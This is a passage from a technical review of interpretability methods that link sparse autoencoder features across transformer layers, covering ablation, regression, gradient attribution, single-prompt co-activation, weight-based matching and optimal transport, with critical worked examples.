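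Droste and colleagues ran a smaller test of the state features. For each of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs of state and update features, they ablated the state feature and measured the change in the update feature. The effect was strong for 91.9% of the pairs. This is better evidence of computation within the block, since the update feature describes what the MLP adds. But the test covers only the top pairs, and it doesn't show that removing the state feature changes the target. Testing the full claim would require ablating the state and update features separately and together, then checking whether the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects.

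The threshold for a strong effect is also fairly low for sparse features. These SAEs have 100 active features per token, so an average feature is active on 0.3% of tokens. If its activation is the same whenever it is active, its standard deviation over all tokens is about 5.5% of that activation, and the threshold of two standard deviations is about 11%.

### Regression on all upstream features

Regression can remove some misleading links without any ablation. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, introduce CircuitLasso, which predicts each downstream feature from all the upstream features at once. If $Z_u$ and $Z_d$ are tables of upstream and downstream activations, with a row for each feature and a column for each piece of text, the method chooses the weights $A$ that minimise

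$$\lVert Z_d - A^{\top} Z_u \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second works like the sparsity penalty in SAE training and pushes most weights to zero. The remaining nonzero weights are the links. This kind of penalised regression is called the lasso.

Fitting all the upstream features together in one regression helps when one of them merely tends to occur alongside the real cause. Suppose upstream features A and B are each active on 1,000 tokens, with 600 tokens in common, and downstream feature D is an exact copy of A. B and D have a correlation of 0.60, which is enough to link them at a cutoff of 0.5. The regression gives B a weight of zero because A already predicts D exactly.

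Regression can still identify the wrong cause. In the weekday example, the block computes the date feature from the seven single-day features, and the general weekday feature has no effect. But the weekday feature predicts the date feature just as well with one weight instead of seven, so the penalty favours it. If two upstream features always have proportional activations, regression can't distinguish them. It also can't account for causes missing from the upstream features, such as information in the SAE's reconstruction error.

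Yin and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 small, using SAEs with 32,768 features per layer and 8,551 sentences from a dataset about grammar. They traced a feature for words ending in "-self" through five layers. The method also linked a layer-11 feature for hunger and thirst to the layer-12 "-self" feature. They consider this link spurious and suggest that it arose because the two kinds of words often appeared in the same sentences.

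They averaged each feature's activation over all the tokens in a sentence, which makes such links more likely because features that fire on different words appear to fire together. Averaging could capture some links through attention, but it can't distinguish them from links due to a shared topic. There were also almost four times as many upstream features as sentences, so many different sets of weights could fit the data equally well. Running the regression on individual tokens would address both problems, although it would miss links between tokens.

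CircuitLasso was almost as accurate as a leading gradient-based method on a benchmark of small transformers with known circuits, and it took a third of the time. Across 17 tasks, its graphs had an average of 3.16 missing or extra links, compared with 2.98 for the gradient-based method. But that test used the models' own components, which are far fewer than SAE features. Yin and colleagues advise against treating the weights as exact causal effects. The method is most useful for shortening the list of links to test by ablation.

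### Estimating effects from gradients

Attribution uses gradients to estimate the effects of many ablations at once. It calculates how fast each downstream feature would change if an upstream activation changed slightly, then multiplies that rate by the upstream activation. For features in adjacent layers, the rates form a matrix:

$$W = E\,J\,D = E\,D + E\,J_{\mathrm{block}}\,D$$

$D$ holds the upstream decoder directions as columns, $E$ holds the downstream encoder directions as rows, and $J$ is the derivative of the later residual stream with respect to the earlier one. The block adds its output to the stream, so $J$ is the identity matrix plus the derivative of that output, $J_{\mathrm{block}}$. The term $ED$ therefore gives the effect along the direct path, and $E J_{\mathrm{block}} D$ gives a first-order estimate of the effect through attention and the MLP.

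*Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, uses such estimates to draw attribution graphs, which show how features affect one another on a particular prompt. Some versions of this method, including the one in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), hold the attention patterns fixed, so their graphs leave out any effect a feature has by changing which tokens the attention heads take information from.

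Gradients can predict the effects of ablations much better than activation statistics can. When Guo and colleagues ablated single features and measured the model's output, gradients correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of the cases where the output changed. A regression on activations did so in only 17–35%.

Attribution is less reliable for TopK SAEs, because a small change can alter which features they keep. Suppose the weakest feature kept has a value of 2.02 and the next strongest has 1.95. If an ablation lowers the first value by 0.1, the SAE keeps the second feature instead, so the first feature's activation falls from 2.02 to 0 and the second's rises from 0 to 1.95. A standard attribution graph holds the original selection fixed, so it predicts a fall of 0.1 for the first feature and no change for the second.

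Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found that ablating one upstream feature changed which downstream features were selected in 74–89% of cases in five pairs of public TopK SAEs for Pythia models. On one of these pairs, the standard graph's predictions had a median error of 0.739, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. Adding the predicted changes to every feature's value and then selecting the top features again reduced the error to 0.121. For a pair of ReLU SAEs, the type used for GPT-2 small in the co-activation study, the standard graph's error was 0.075.

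Li also found that rerunning the block was faster than using the improved graph for the number of ablations in a typical test. On an Nvidia A100, 48 ablations on one token took 2.9 milliseconds by rerunning the block and 10.3 milliseconds with the graph. An analyst checking a shortlist of links between adjacent layers therefore has little reason to estimate the effects.

Even an exact change in a TopK feature can exaggerate what happened inside the model. Li found that the features entering and leaving the selection typically implied a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real change in the residual stream, with the SAE's reconstruction error making up the difference. When Li put the predicted downstream activations back into the model without updating that error, the more accurate activations were worse at predicting the model's output. On a test of subject–verb agreement, their average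 error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. The SAEs that Droste and colleagues trained for Pythia-160M are also TopK, so some of the strong effects they found may come from features crossing the cutoff after a small change in the residual stream.

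## Linking features within a single prompt

A single prompt, rather than ten million tokens of text, may be enough to find the features behind one answer. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) linked features across the layers of Gemma 2 2B by correlating their activations over a single prompt of about 30 tokens, then used the linked groups to change the model's answers. The first version, from June 2025, covered one task. The final version appeared in July 2026 as *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* and covers three.

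### Building the network

A typical prompt names the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, then ends with "The capital city of China is". The method has five steps:

1. Run the prompt through the model and record every layer's SAE activations on each token, leaving out the marker that opens the text.
2. At each layer, keep the features that are among the five strongest on at least one token.
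3. Link two of these features in adjacent layers if their Pearson correlation over the prompt's tokens is above 0.9.
4. Remove features that Neuronpedia lists with an activation density above 0.01, along with any features left without links.
5. Divide the rest into connected components, which are groups where a path of links joins any two features.

The second step discards most of the active features. The five it keeps are only 4–8% of those active on a token in these SAEs, based on the averages in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). The fourth step shrinks the selection further by removing any dense features among the five without replacing them with the next sparse ones.

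For questions about countries, each prompt produced around 70 components. Deng and colleagues ablated each component and used KL divergence to measure how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Usually only two or three components had a large effect.

### Perfect correlations from a single token

A correlation of 0.9 over a short prompt is much weaker evidence than the same figure over a corpus. Take the six tokens "The capital city of China is" and four made-up features:

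| Layer | Feature responds to | The | capital | city | of | China | is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | China | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | Names that follow "of" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | East Asia | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | Fine tableware | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

All four pairings of a layer-4 feature with a layer-5 feature have a correlation of exactly 1, because each row is a multiple of every other row and Pearson correlation ignores scale. The method would therefore link the feature for names after "of" to the tableware feature as strongly as it links the China feature to the East Asia feature.

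In general, if two features are each active on one token of a prompt with $T$ tokens, their correlation can take only two values:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if they share the token} \\ -\dfrac{1}{T-1} & \text{if they don't} \end{cases}$$

For six tokens, the second value is −0.2. The correlation shows only whether the two features fired on the same token. Over a large corpus, the tableware feature would also fire on "plates" and "porcelain", where the China feature would not, and the correlation would fall.

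The correlation can be high even if the features are also active on different tokens. Suppose the upstream feature has an activation of 10 on "China" and 2 on "is", the downstream feature has 10 on "China" and 2 on "capital", and both are zero elsewhere. Only one of the three tokens with any activation activates both features, but their correlation over the six tokens is still 0.95 because the activations on "China" are much larger than the others.

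Using the full prompt of about 32 tokens has limited benefit because the country in question still appears only once, at the end. If two unrelated features were each active on one random token, they would be active on the same token one time in 32. With 60 such features at each of two adjacent layers, about 112 of the 3,600 pairs would correlate perfectly by chance.

A feature active on only one token is kept in the second step only if it is among the five strongest on that token, so each token contributes at most five such features per layer and 25 links between adjacent layers. All the links for that token fall into the same component. If every layer has at least one such feature, the component runs from the first layer to the last, and it may be little more than a list of the strongest features on the word "China".

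Features for the relation, such as "capital city", have somewhat better evidence because those words occur four times in the prompt. But the four occurrences are nearly identical, and the prompt never uses "capital" to mean money, so it gives no way to tell a feature for the word from a feature for seats of government.

### What pruning, repetition and intervention add

Removing dense features uses information from outside the prompt. It should remove many features that fire on "China" for generic reasons, perhaps including the one for names after "of". The tableware feature would survive because it is rare. The cutoff is also fairly loose for this purpose, since a feature with a density of 0.01 has about a 28% chance of firing somewhere in 32 tokens if its activations are spread at random.

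Deng and colleagues next compared components across prompts. They defined the China component as the features common to the China components from the capital, currency and language prompts, and defined each relation's component the same way across countries. The China components from the capital and currency prompts were identical, and the language components from the China and Nigeria prompts were nearly identical.

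Requiring a link to appear in more than one text sample can remove most false links. *Preliminary results on building graphs from SAEs*, a LessWrong post, linked features within one layer of Gemma 2 27B using 30 random samples of text, and estimated the number of false links by shuffling the activations. About 96% of the 204,609 links that appeared in at least one sample were probably due to chance, compared with an estimated 3.5% of the 57,047 that appeared in at least two.

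That result doesn't carry over directly, because the samples in the post contained different text. The three China prompts share a template, the same three example countries and the word "China" near the end. Intersecting their features removes one that fires on "China" only when the question is about money, but keeps one that fires on "China" in any sentence, whether that feature represents the country or the tableware.

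Intervention is the strongest of the three checks because it tests whether removing a whole component changes the answer. On the capital prompt, the model initially gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. After Deng and colleagues ablated the China component, the most likely answers were "Madrid" (39%), "Warsaw" and "Rome", which are all capitals of other countries. When they ablated the capital component instead, the top prediction was "the", at 12%, followed by "China". Ablating the currency component had a smaller effect, reducing the probability of "Yuan" from 80% to 59% but leaving it the most likely answer.

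### Changing the model's answers

The main test was steering, which means altering activations during a run to push the output in a chosen direction. Deng and colleagues ablated the component for a concept in the prompt and amplified the component for its replacement. When they replaced China with Nigeria, the model answered "Abuja" to a question about China's capital, "Naira" to one about its currency and "English" to one about its language. They could also change the country and the relation together, so that the model answered a question about China's currency with Nigeria's capital.

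They used three tasks:

- *Country facts*: the capital, currency and main language of ten countries.
- *Word translation*: 11 English words into Spanish, French and German.
- *Verb transformation*: a synonym, an antonym, the past tense, the capitalised form and the first letter of eight verbs.

The table shows how often the model gave the answer that the researchers were steering towards. A "concept" is a country, word or verb.

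| Task | New concept | New relation | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |
| Country facts, single feature only | 83% | 83% | 75% |

The steering prompts were direct questions, worded differently from the prompts that produced the components, so the groups aren't tied to one template. Gemma 2 9B gave similar results on country facts (93%, 97% and 92%).

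In 12 of the 270 tests of a new country, the original answer already counted as correct, because France, Germany and Spain all use the euro and English is the listed language for Nigeria, the UK and the US. Leaving these tests out would lower the 96% by less than half a point.

The choice of steering strength matters more. Deng and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and reported the one with the highest success rate on the same tests. For a new country, the best strength was 0.1. The success rate was 87% at 0.05, 54% at 0.2, and 22% at 0.25. The reported rates are therefore best cases, and an analyst with a new task would have to tune the strength again.

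The bottom row of the table shows the results of steering with only the feature whose ablation changed the output most. That feature alone produces most of the effect, and adding the rest of the group increases it by 10 to 15 percentage points. Deng and colleagues take the difference as evidence that the model spreads a concept over many features. This is plausible, but a fair comparison would tune the steering strength separately for the single feature, because amplifying one feature changes the residual stream less than amplifying a whole group at the same strength.

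Results on verb transformation were poor and uneven. When the researchers changed both the verb and the transformation, the model produced the right first letter 79% of the time but never the right antonym or past tense. Steering towards capitalisation sometimes produced a capitalised description of the original task, such as "The Past Tense Of The Word". Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads may handle relations as broad as the past tense. The way the method forms links may also contribute, because it collects features that fire on particular words in the prompt. This suits a country or a named language better than an operation the model applies to any verb.

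The program extracts components automatically, but the researchers then selected and sometimes combined them by hand, using rules that differed between tasks. Feature descriptions weren't always a reliable guide, since none of the descriptions for the influential components from prompts about Spain mentioned Spain. Deng and colleagues propose automating the selection by ranking components by their effect and keeping the top ones that the prompts share, but they haven't tested this.

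The range of tasks was also narrow. They tried Spanish verb conjugation, facts about Nobel laureates and animal classification, but Gemma 2 2B couldn't answer those questions reliably even without steering.

The method did much worse with transcoders, the networks that imitate a model's MLPs. Steering the target language of a translation succeeded about 27% of the time, compared with 98% for SAEs. To get even this result, the researchers had to lower the correlation threshold to 0.7 and skip the density step, and they found usable components for only seven of the 11 words. On some prompts, they could ablate almost all of the strongest transcoder features without changing the answer. They think part of the relevant information was in the transcoders' reconstruction error.

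### Side effects and position in the model

If a component represents only China, ablating it shouldn't affect a question about Japan or a translation. The model answered every prompt correctly before ablation, so any figure below 100% in this table is damage:

| Components ablated | Accuracy on country facts | On word translation | On verb transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
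| Word translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verb transformation | 73% | 64% | 63% |

The within-task figures exclude questions about the ablated concept or relation. Ablating the country components has quite specific effects, but ablating the verb components harms performance on everything tested, so their low steering rates may reflect general disruption as well as a poor choice of features. The test covers only ablation, but steering also amplifies a second component, which could have its own side effects.

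Concept components generally start in earlier layers than relation components. Eight of the ten country components begin in the first layer, as do all those for words and verbs. The China component spans nearly the whole model, while Nigeria's is concentrated in the early and middle layers. Most relation components occupy only the last quarter to half of the layers. Deng and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy in which concrete things come before abstract relations.

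The country components start early, which fits Cho and colleagues' finding that single-word features are concentrated in early layers, since the first layer can detect a country's name without any context. But it can also detect the word "capital" without context, so this doesn't explain why the relation components appear late. Early features for "capital" may have formed separate components that the researchers passed over because ablating them had little effect.

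In the relation components for country facts, features in later layers also had more effect on the output when ablated. This doesn't necessarily mean they are more abstract. Cho and colleagues found that ablating a late feature changes the output directly, while ablating an early one disrupts the layers that follow, which may repair some of the damage. For translation languages and capitalisation, features in earlier layers had more effect.

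Correlating over tokens also limits how far a component can follow a computation. The model has to answer at the last token, "is", so attention must carry information there from "China". Suppose an upstream feature is active only on "China" and its downstream counterpart is equally active on "China" and "is". Their correlation over 32 tokens is 0.70, which is too low for the method to keep the link, so it drops the link where the information moves between tokens.

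### Why a working group doesn't confirm its links

Successful steering shows that a group of features together affects the answer predictably on new prompts, which the correlations alone could not show. It doesn't show that the links inside the group are real, because the intervention never uses those links once the method has produced the list of features.

Steering also hides any influence that one feature in the group has on another, because the researchers alter features at many layers in the same run. A downstream feature gets its new activation whether or not the upstream feature would have caused it. Steering can also work even if some features in the group contribute nothing. For example, if the tableware feature were in the China component, ablating the whole component could still turn "Beijing" into "Madrid".

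A group of features can have a joint effect even when none of them are linked. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, suppressed three features from a single layer of Qwen3-1.7B. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three replaced content in some of these texts with placeholders. A strict test flagged 7 of 72 completions, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers pushed the residual stream equally far in random directions. A similar experiment on Gemma 2 2B also damaged unrelated tasks.

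Testing the nodes of a graph can be a misleading way to draw conclusions about its edges. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that were copying a token from earlier in the prompt. They tested each circuit twice, first with only the connections that the search had selected and then with every outgoing connection from the selected components. The second test raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Circuits with different connections also did the same job, so good performance didn't identify one correct set of edges. These circuits consisted of attention heads and MLPs, but a graph of SAE features has many more possible edges and could easily have the same problem.

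The most useful missing comparison is with a group of features chosen without correlations. An analyst could take the same number of sparse features that are strongly active on "China", ignoring the links, and tune the steering strength in the same way. If this group steered the model equally well, the correlation step would have added nothing. Selecting features by gradients may also be a strong alternative, since Guo and colleagues found that sets chosen this way had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by how well their activations correlated with the output. To check an individual link, the analyst would still have to ablate the upstream feature alone and measure the downstream one.

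## Matching without co-activation: weights, contexts and shared dictionaries

Measuring co-activation requires running millions of tokens through the model, and the resulting links depend on which text the analyst used. Comparing the two SAEs' weights avoids both problems because it needs no text. Other methods compare the contexts in which features fire, or train one dictionary for several layers so that features don't need to be matched.

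### Comparing decoder directions

The simplest weight-based score is the cosine similarity of two features' decoder directions, which equals their dot product, $d_i\cdot d_j$, if both directions have length one. A score of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Similar decoder directions plausibly indicate a match because the residual stream carries features forward. Suppose a fear feature with decoder direction $d_i$ has an activation of 8 at layer 4. Unless the next attention layer or MLP writes something along $d_i$, the stream at layer 5 still contains $8d_i$. An SAE that reconstructs this part of the stream with one feature will be most accurate if that feature's decoder direction is close to $d_i$.

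The score also takes little compute. Comparing every pair takes one matrix product, with 768 multiplications per pair in GPT-2 small. The co-activation program needs one multiplication per pair for every token, so a single matrix of products over 10 million tokens takes about 13,000 times as many multiplications, not counting the compute needed to run the model.

Low scores can arise by chance. The cosine of two random directions in 768 dimensions typically differs from zero by about 0.04, but the best of 24,576 random candidates would score about 0.15. Real decoder directions are less evenly spread, and Cho and colleagues put the average for random pairs at about 0.1.

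Cosine similarity and co-activation can give different matches. If a block rotates a feature's direction, the features before and after it can fire on the same tokens but have a low cosine similarity. Features with similar directions can also fire on different tokens. For example, the "evidence" features at one layer of GPT-2 small have similar directions but seem to fire on different occurrences of the word. An upstream feature for "evidence" in court cases could therefore have a high cosine similarity with a downstream one for "evidence" in science, even if the two never fire on the same token.

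How far the method can be trusted depends on the layer and the model. Cho and colleagues found the 50 main dimensions along which each layer's decoder directions vary, then measured how well these lined up between neighbouring layers, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect fit:

| Step | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 to 1 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Layers 1 to 5, range over four steps | 0.95–0.96 | 0.34–0.42 |
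| Later layers, average | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Two random sets of 50 dimensions, by calculation | 0.22 | 0.13 |

In GPT-2 small, the similarity of the main dimensions between layers 0 and 1 is barely above chance, which is consistent with the large share of layer-0 features that have no close match by cosine. After that, the main dimensions hardly change. They change much more in Gemma, even though over 95% of its features in later layers have a counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.3, so individual directions can persist while the overall pattern of variation changes.

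Features whose directions persist also tend to keep their meaning. In GPT-2 small, explanation scores were 0.682 for the closest matches, whose cosines were more than 50 standard deviations above chance, and 0.157 for weak matches, whose cosines were less than five standard deviations above. These scores cover only the two extremes, so an analyst still needs a cutoff for the pairs in between.

The most persistent pairs are overwhelmingly features for single words. Cosine matching suits them because the decoder direction of such a feature tends to point along the word's embedding, the vector with which the stream begins. The average cosine between the two is 0.67, compared with 0.39 for other features. The direction is therefore in the stream before any block has computed anything, which is not true of features that depend on context.

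### SAE Match

Balagansky and colleagues developed SAE Match, a weight-based method that pairs each feature with exactly one partner and accounts for differences in scale. They applied it to the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. These SAEs have a learned threshold $\theta_i$ for each feature and set any activation below it to zero. Residual stream vectors get longer with depth, and the thresholds grow with them.

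The method's first step folds each threshold into the feature's weights. It divides the feature's activation by $\theta_i$ and multiplies its decoder direction by the same number:

$$z_i' = \frac{z_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad d_i' = \theta_i\,d_i, \qquad z_i'\,d_i' = z_i\,d_i$$

The reconstruction doesn't change, but the activations of different layers are now on a common scale. For the two fear features, with made-up thresholds of 2 and 5:

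| | 4/0 | 5/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 2 | 5 |
| Activation on "fear" | 8 | 20 |
| Activation after folding | 4 | 4 |
| Length of decoder direction after folding | 2 | 5 |

After folding, the layer-4 activation can replace the layer-5 one. Multiplying 4 by the layer-5 direction of length 5 gives the correct contribution of 20. Without folding, the contribution would be only 8.

The second step looks for the one-to-one matching $\pi$ with the smallest total squared distance between folded directions:

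$$\min_{\pi}\ \sum_i \big\lVert \theta_i d_i - \theta_{\pi(i)} d_{\pi(i)} \big\rVert^2$$

Each squared distance equals $\theta_i^2 + \theta_{\pi(i)}^2 - 2\,\theta_i\theta_{\pi(i)}\,(d_i\cdot d_{\pi(i)})$. Every feature appears exactly once, so the squared thresholds add up to the same total for any matching. The method therefore maximises the sum of the cosines, each weighted by the product of the two thresholds. This is cosine matching with a one-to-one rule and extra weight for features with high thresholds. The full version also compares encoder weights and biases. Between layers 19 and 20, decoder directions alone worked about as well as the full version, while encoder directions alone did much worse.

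The third step extends the matches across several layers. If one matching links layer 10 to layer 11 and another links layer 11 to layer 12, applying them in turn links layer 10 to layer 12 without a new search.

Balagansky and colleagues found almost no matches with the same meaning before about layer 10, but they relied on Neuronpedia's descriptions of the features. Each experiment used about 1,600 GPT-4o mini ratings, covering 100 chains of features through 16 layers. Matched features in the early layers still fired together to some extent, so the descriptions may have made those matches look worse than they were.

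They also matched features at layers 10, 12 and 20 directly with those at each later layer. The ratings fell gradually but remained fairly high for about five layers. Chained matches did nearly as well over short distances and then fell behind, as one would expect if errors accumulate. If 90% of matches are right at each step, only 59% of five-step chains have no wrong link.

In a second test, the researchers skipped a layer. They took the feature activations at one layer, assigned them to the matched features at the next and decoded the result with the next layer's SAE. From about layer 10 onward, the model predicted text almost as well with this substitute as with the real stream. But it did about equally well when they used the earlier SAE's reconstruction without any matching. One layer changes the stream so little that the test can show the matches do little harm, but not that they capture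 what the layer does.

Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that the one-to-one rule is the method's main limitation. The remaining distance between matched features helps identify forced matches, since feature pairs with smaller distances had more similar descriptions. These distances vary between pairs of layers, so each pair of layers needs its own cutoff.

### Tracing features to attention and the MLP

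A match in the previous layer's residual stream shows where a feature came from only if the feature already existed there. Laptev and colleagues therefore also looked for matches in the attention and MLP outputs. The model adds these outputs to the previous stream to produce the new one, so the directions of all three SAEs are comparable.

The similarities suggest where the feature came from:

| Best cosine with the previous stream | Best cosine with attention or MLP output | Likely origin |
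|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The stream carried the feature forward |
| High | High | The block changed an existing feature |
| Low | High | The block created the feature |
| Low | Low | Cosine similarity can't explain it |

For example, feature 17/8130 in Gemma 2 2B responds to gauge bosons, a family of particles. Its best match in the previous residual stream (cosine similarity 0.48) responds to particle physics experiments, while its best match in the MLP output (0.79) responds to gauge theories. Laptev and colleagues infer that the MLP added theoretical content to an existing physics feature. Co-activation between residual-stream SAEs alone couldn't have shown the MLP's contribution.

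The method works only if all the SAEs describe vectors in the same space. Gemma Scope's attention SAEs read a vector of 2,048 numbers from inside the attention layer, while the stream's vectors have 2,304, so the researchers had to train their own attention SAEs on the output that the model adds to the stream.

They used co-activation to check the matches. When a feature had a high cosine similarity with the MLP output, its MLP match tended to be active, and the same was true for the residual stream. In Gemma, however, the most common result was that none of the three matches was active.

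That result bears on cosine matching in general. If the matched feature is often inactive when the downstream feature fires, the pair has low necessity, however similar the two directions are. Laptev and colleagues suggest sporadic activations or matching errors as explanations. Uneven sparsity could also contribute.

They also tested the matches causally at layers 6, 12 and 18. Removing a feature's closest match from the model's state turned the feature off more often than removing a random choice from the five closest. Some of this advantage comes from the method itself, because subtracting a direction very similar to the feature's own directly weakens the feature. When a feature had several active matches, they usually had to remove all of them to turn it off.

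To trace a feature back through several layers, Laptev and colleagues chain the best matches from layer to layer. One chain starts from 12/14455, a feature for London, and leads back to features for fashion. They connect this to an earlier finding that strongly amplifying the London feature made the model write about fashion. The fashion features may be real ancestors of the London feature, but the chain could also have drifted, because the method always takes the best match and chaining cosines is no more reliable than chaining correlations.

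Their comparison with SAE Match suggests that neither folding nor the one-to-one rule improves the choice of partners. Between layers 14 and 15, plain cosine matching explained 79.1% of the variance in the later stream, compared with 78.6% for the best one-to-one matching. Folding had almost no effect on which pairs the method found. It helped only when the researchers then used the matches to approximate the next layer, raising the explained variance from about 75% to 78.6%. This is because folding corrects the size of a feature's contribution but leaves its direction unchanged, as in the made-up example of the fear features.

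### Comparing the contexts in which features fire

A single decoder direction leaves out much of what a feature does. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, describe each feature by the contexts that activate it most strongly. Their method has four steps:

1. For each feature, find up to 500 tokens on which its activation is highest.
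2. Give each of these tokens a weight proportional to the activation, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. Represent every token by the model's state at one chosen layer, even for features from another layer.
4. Measure how far one feature's weighted set of points has to move to become the other's.

The third step makes features from different layers comparable. The two layers may use different directions for the same content, but a token has the same position in the text at both. When an upstream feature fires on a token, the method therefore uses that token's state at the downstream layer instead of its upstream state.

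The fourth step is an optimal-transport problem. Let $w_p$ be the weights of the first feature's tokens, $v_q$ those of the second's, and $x_p$ and $x_q$ the tokens' states. The distance is

$$D = \min_{m \ge 0} \sum_{p,q} m_{pq}\,\lVert x_p - x_q \rVert, \qquad \sum_q m_{pq} = w_p, \quad \sum_p m_{pq} = v_q$$

where $m_{pq}$ is the amount of weight moved from token $p$ to token $q$. Suppose the states lie on a line, with "panic" at 0, "fear" at 1, "dread" at 2 and "Tuesday" at 10. An upstream feature has 60% of its weight on "fear" and 40% on "panic". A downstream feature with 60% on "fear" and 40% on "dread" is at a distance of 0.8, because the cheapest plan has the same total cost as moving 40% of the weight two units. A downstream feature that fires only on "Tuesday" is at a distance of 9.4.

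This is close to co-activation with partial credit for similar tokens. Two features that fire on the same tokens in the same proportions have a distance of zero. The distance can also be small when they fire on different tokens that the model represents similarly, whereas Jaccard similarity counts only shared tokens. That helps when the sample is too small for two rare features to coincide often, but it can also mislead. Features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" never fire together but have similar contexts, so if the other dictionary has no Monday feature, its Tuesday feature may well be the closest match for Monday.

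Cao and colleagues tested the method on 100 features for each pair of layers. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote a caption for each feature from the tokens that activate it, then judged whether the captions of matched features were similar. The table gives the percentage that it judged similar:

| Model and layers | Optimal transport | Decoder cosine | SAE Match | Gradient attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
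| GPT-2 small, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 | 8.6 |
| GPT-2 small, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 10.6 |
| GPT-2 small, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 | 27.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 11.6 |

For neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small, the two-point lead over cosine similarity is too small to mean much. The published error margins of about two points reflect only the variation between five runs of the judge on the same features. With 100 features, sampling alone gives a standard error of nearly five points. When Cao and colleagues reran their method with the same setting for another experiment, it scored 72.2%.

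The lead in Gemma is far too large to be chance, but the Gemma SAEs read MLP outputs, while the GPT-2 SAEs read the residual stream. Decoder directions are usually expected to be similar in adjacent layers because the residual stream at layer 13, for example, contains most of the stream at layer 12. That reason doesn't apply to MLP outputs, since each is a new vector that doesn't carry over the previous MLP's output. A match therefore shows that two MLPs respond to similar contexts, not that one feature persists. The result shows that comparing contexts works where comparing directions doesn't, but it doesn't show that cosine matching fails in Gemma's residual stream.

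The SAE Match scores should be read with similar caution. Cao and colleagues linked each feature to the nearest folded direction and left out the one-to-one rule. Without that rule, the squared lengths no longer cancel, and short directions have an advantage. For example, if the target direction has length 10, a candidate of length 20 with a cosine of 0.8 is at a squared distance of 180, while an unrelated candidate of length 1 with a cosine of 0 is at 101 and would be chosen instead. The original method, which includes the rule, might have scored better.

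None of the baselines was a Pearson or Jaccard match, so the study doesn't show whether optimal transport is better than co-activation. There is some reason to think that the gap would be small for neighbouring layers. Most of the method's success seems to come from using activating tokens at all, because much simpler versions did nearly as well:

| Version | GPT-2 small, 5 and 6 | Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 |
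|---|---|---|
| Full method | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Average state of the activating tokens, no transport | 66.4% | 55.2% |
| 16 strongest tokens | 71.6% | 61.0% |
| Single strongest token | 51.8% | 37.6% |

Even using only the strongest token gave better matches in Gemma than decoder cosine. Between layers farther apart, the average state sometimes beat the full method, for example by 39.6% to 33.6% between layers 12 and 25 of Gemma. Co-activation also uses the activating tokens, and it keeps track of whether two features fire on exactly the same ones.

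The test favours methods based on contexts, because the judge's captions come from the tokens on which each feature is most active, and the method picks features whose most active tokens are similar. Cao and colleagues included a less circular test that replaced features with their matches and measured how well the model still predicted text. The methods performed almost equally on it. In neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small, the loss was 3.775 for optimal transport, 3.774 for cosine similarity and 3.776 for SAE Match.

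Another of their experiments used features whose meaning is easier to identify. They ran all 100 sums of two single digits through Gemma 2 2B and drew each feature's activations as a ten-by-ten grid, so that a feature for "the first number is 5" shows up as one row. Ten volunteers, who didn't know which method had produced which match, rated the optimal-transport matches well above the others. The test was within one layer, and correlating the grids directly would have been an obvious baseline.

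In this test, chaining matches through the intermediate layers gave worse results than direct matching in GPT-2 small. Between layers 5 and 11, the judge accepted 20.0% of direct cosine matches but only 7.8% of chained ones. For SAE Match, the figures were 22.2% and 6.8%. For Gemma's MLP outputs, there was no consistent difference. Laptev and colleagues chain short steps because they consider direct matching over long distances difficult.

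Like co-activation, the method needs enough text. The GPT-2 test used 128,000 tokens and only features active on at least 30 of them, which excludes any feature with a density below about 0.0002. The method also keeps only the strongest activations, so it can fail to distinguish a broad feature from a narrow one. If a general "evidence" feature is most active in court reports, its 500 strongest tokens may look just like those of a feature active only in court reports.

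### Learning one dictionary for several layers

Three designs avoid matching by letting a single feature cover several layers.

A *multi-layer SAE* uses the same encoder and decoder at every layer. Feature 100 then means the same thing throughout the model, and an analyst can follow it by reading its activation at each layer. However, a feature must also have the same decoder direction at every layer. If the first block of GPT-2 small rotates the direction for a word, the SAE needs two features for that word, and the analyst again has to match them.

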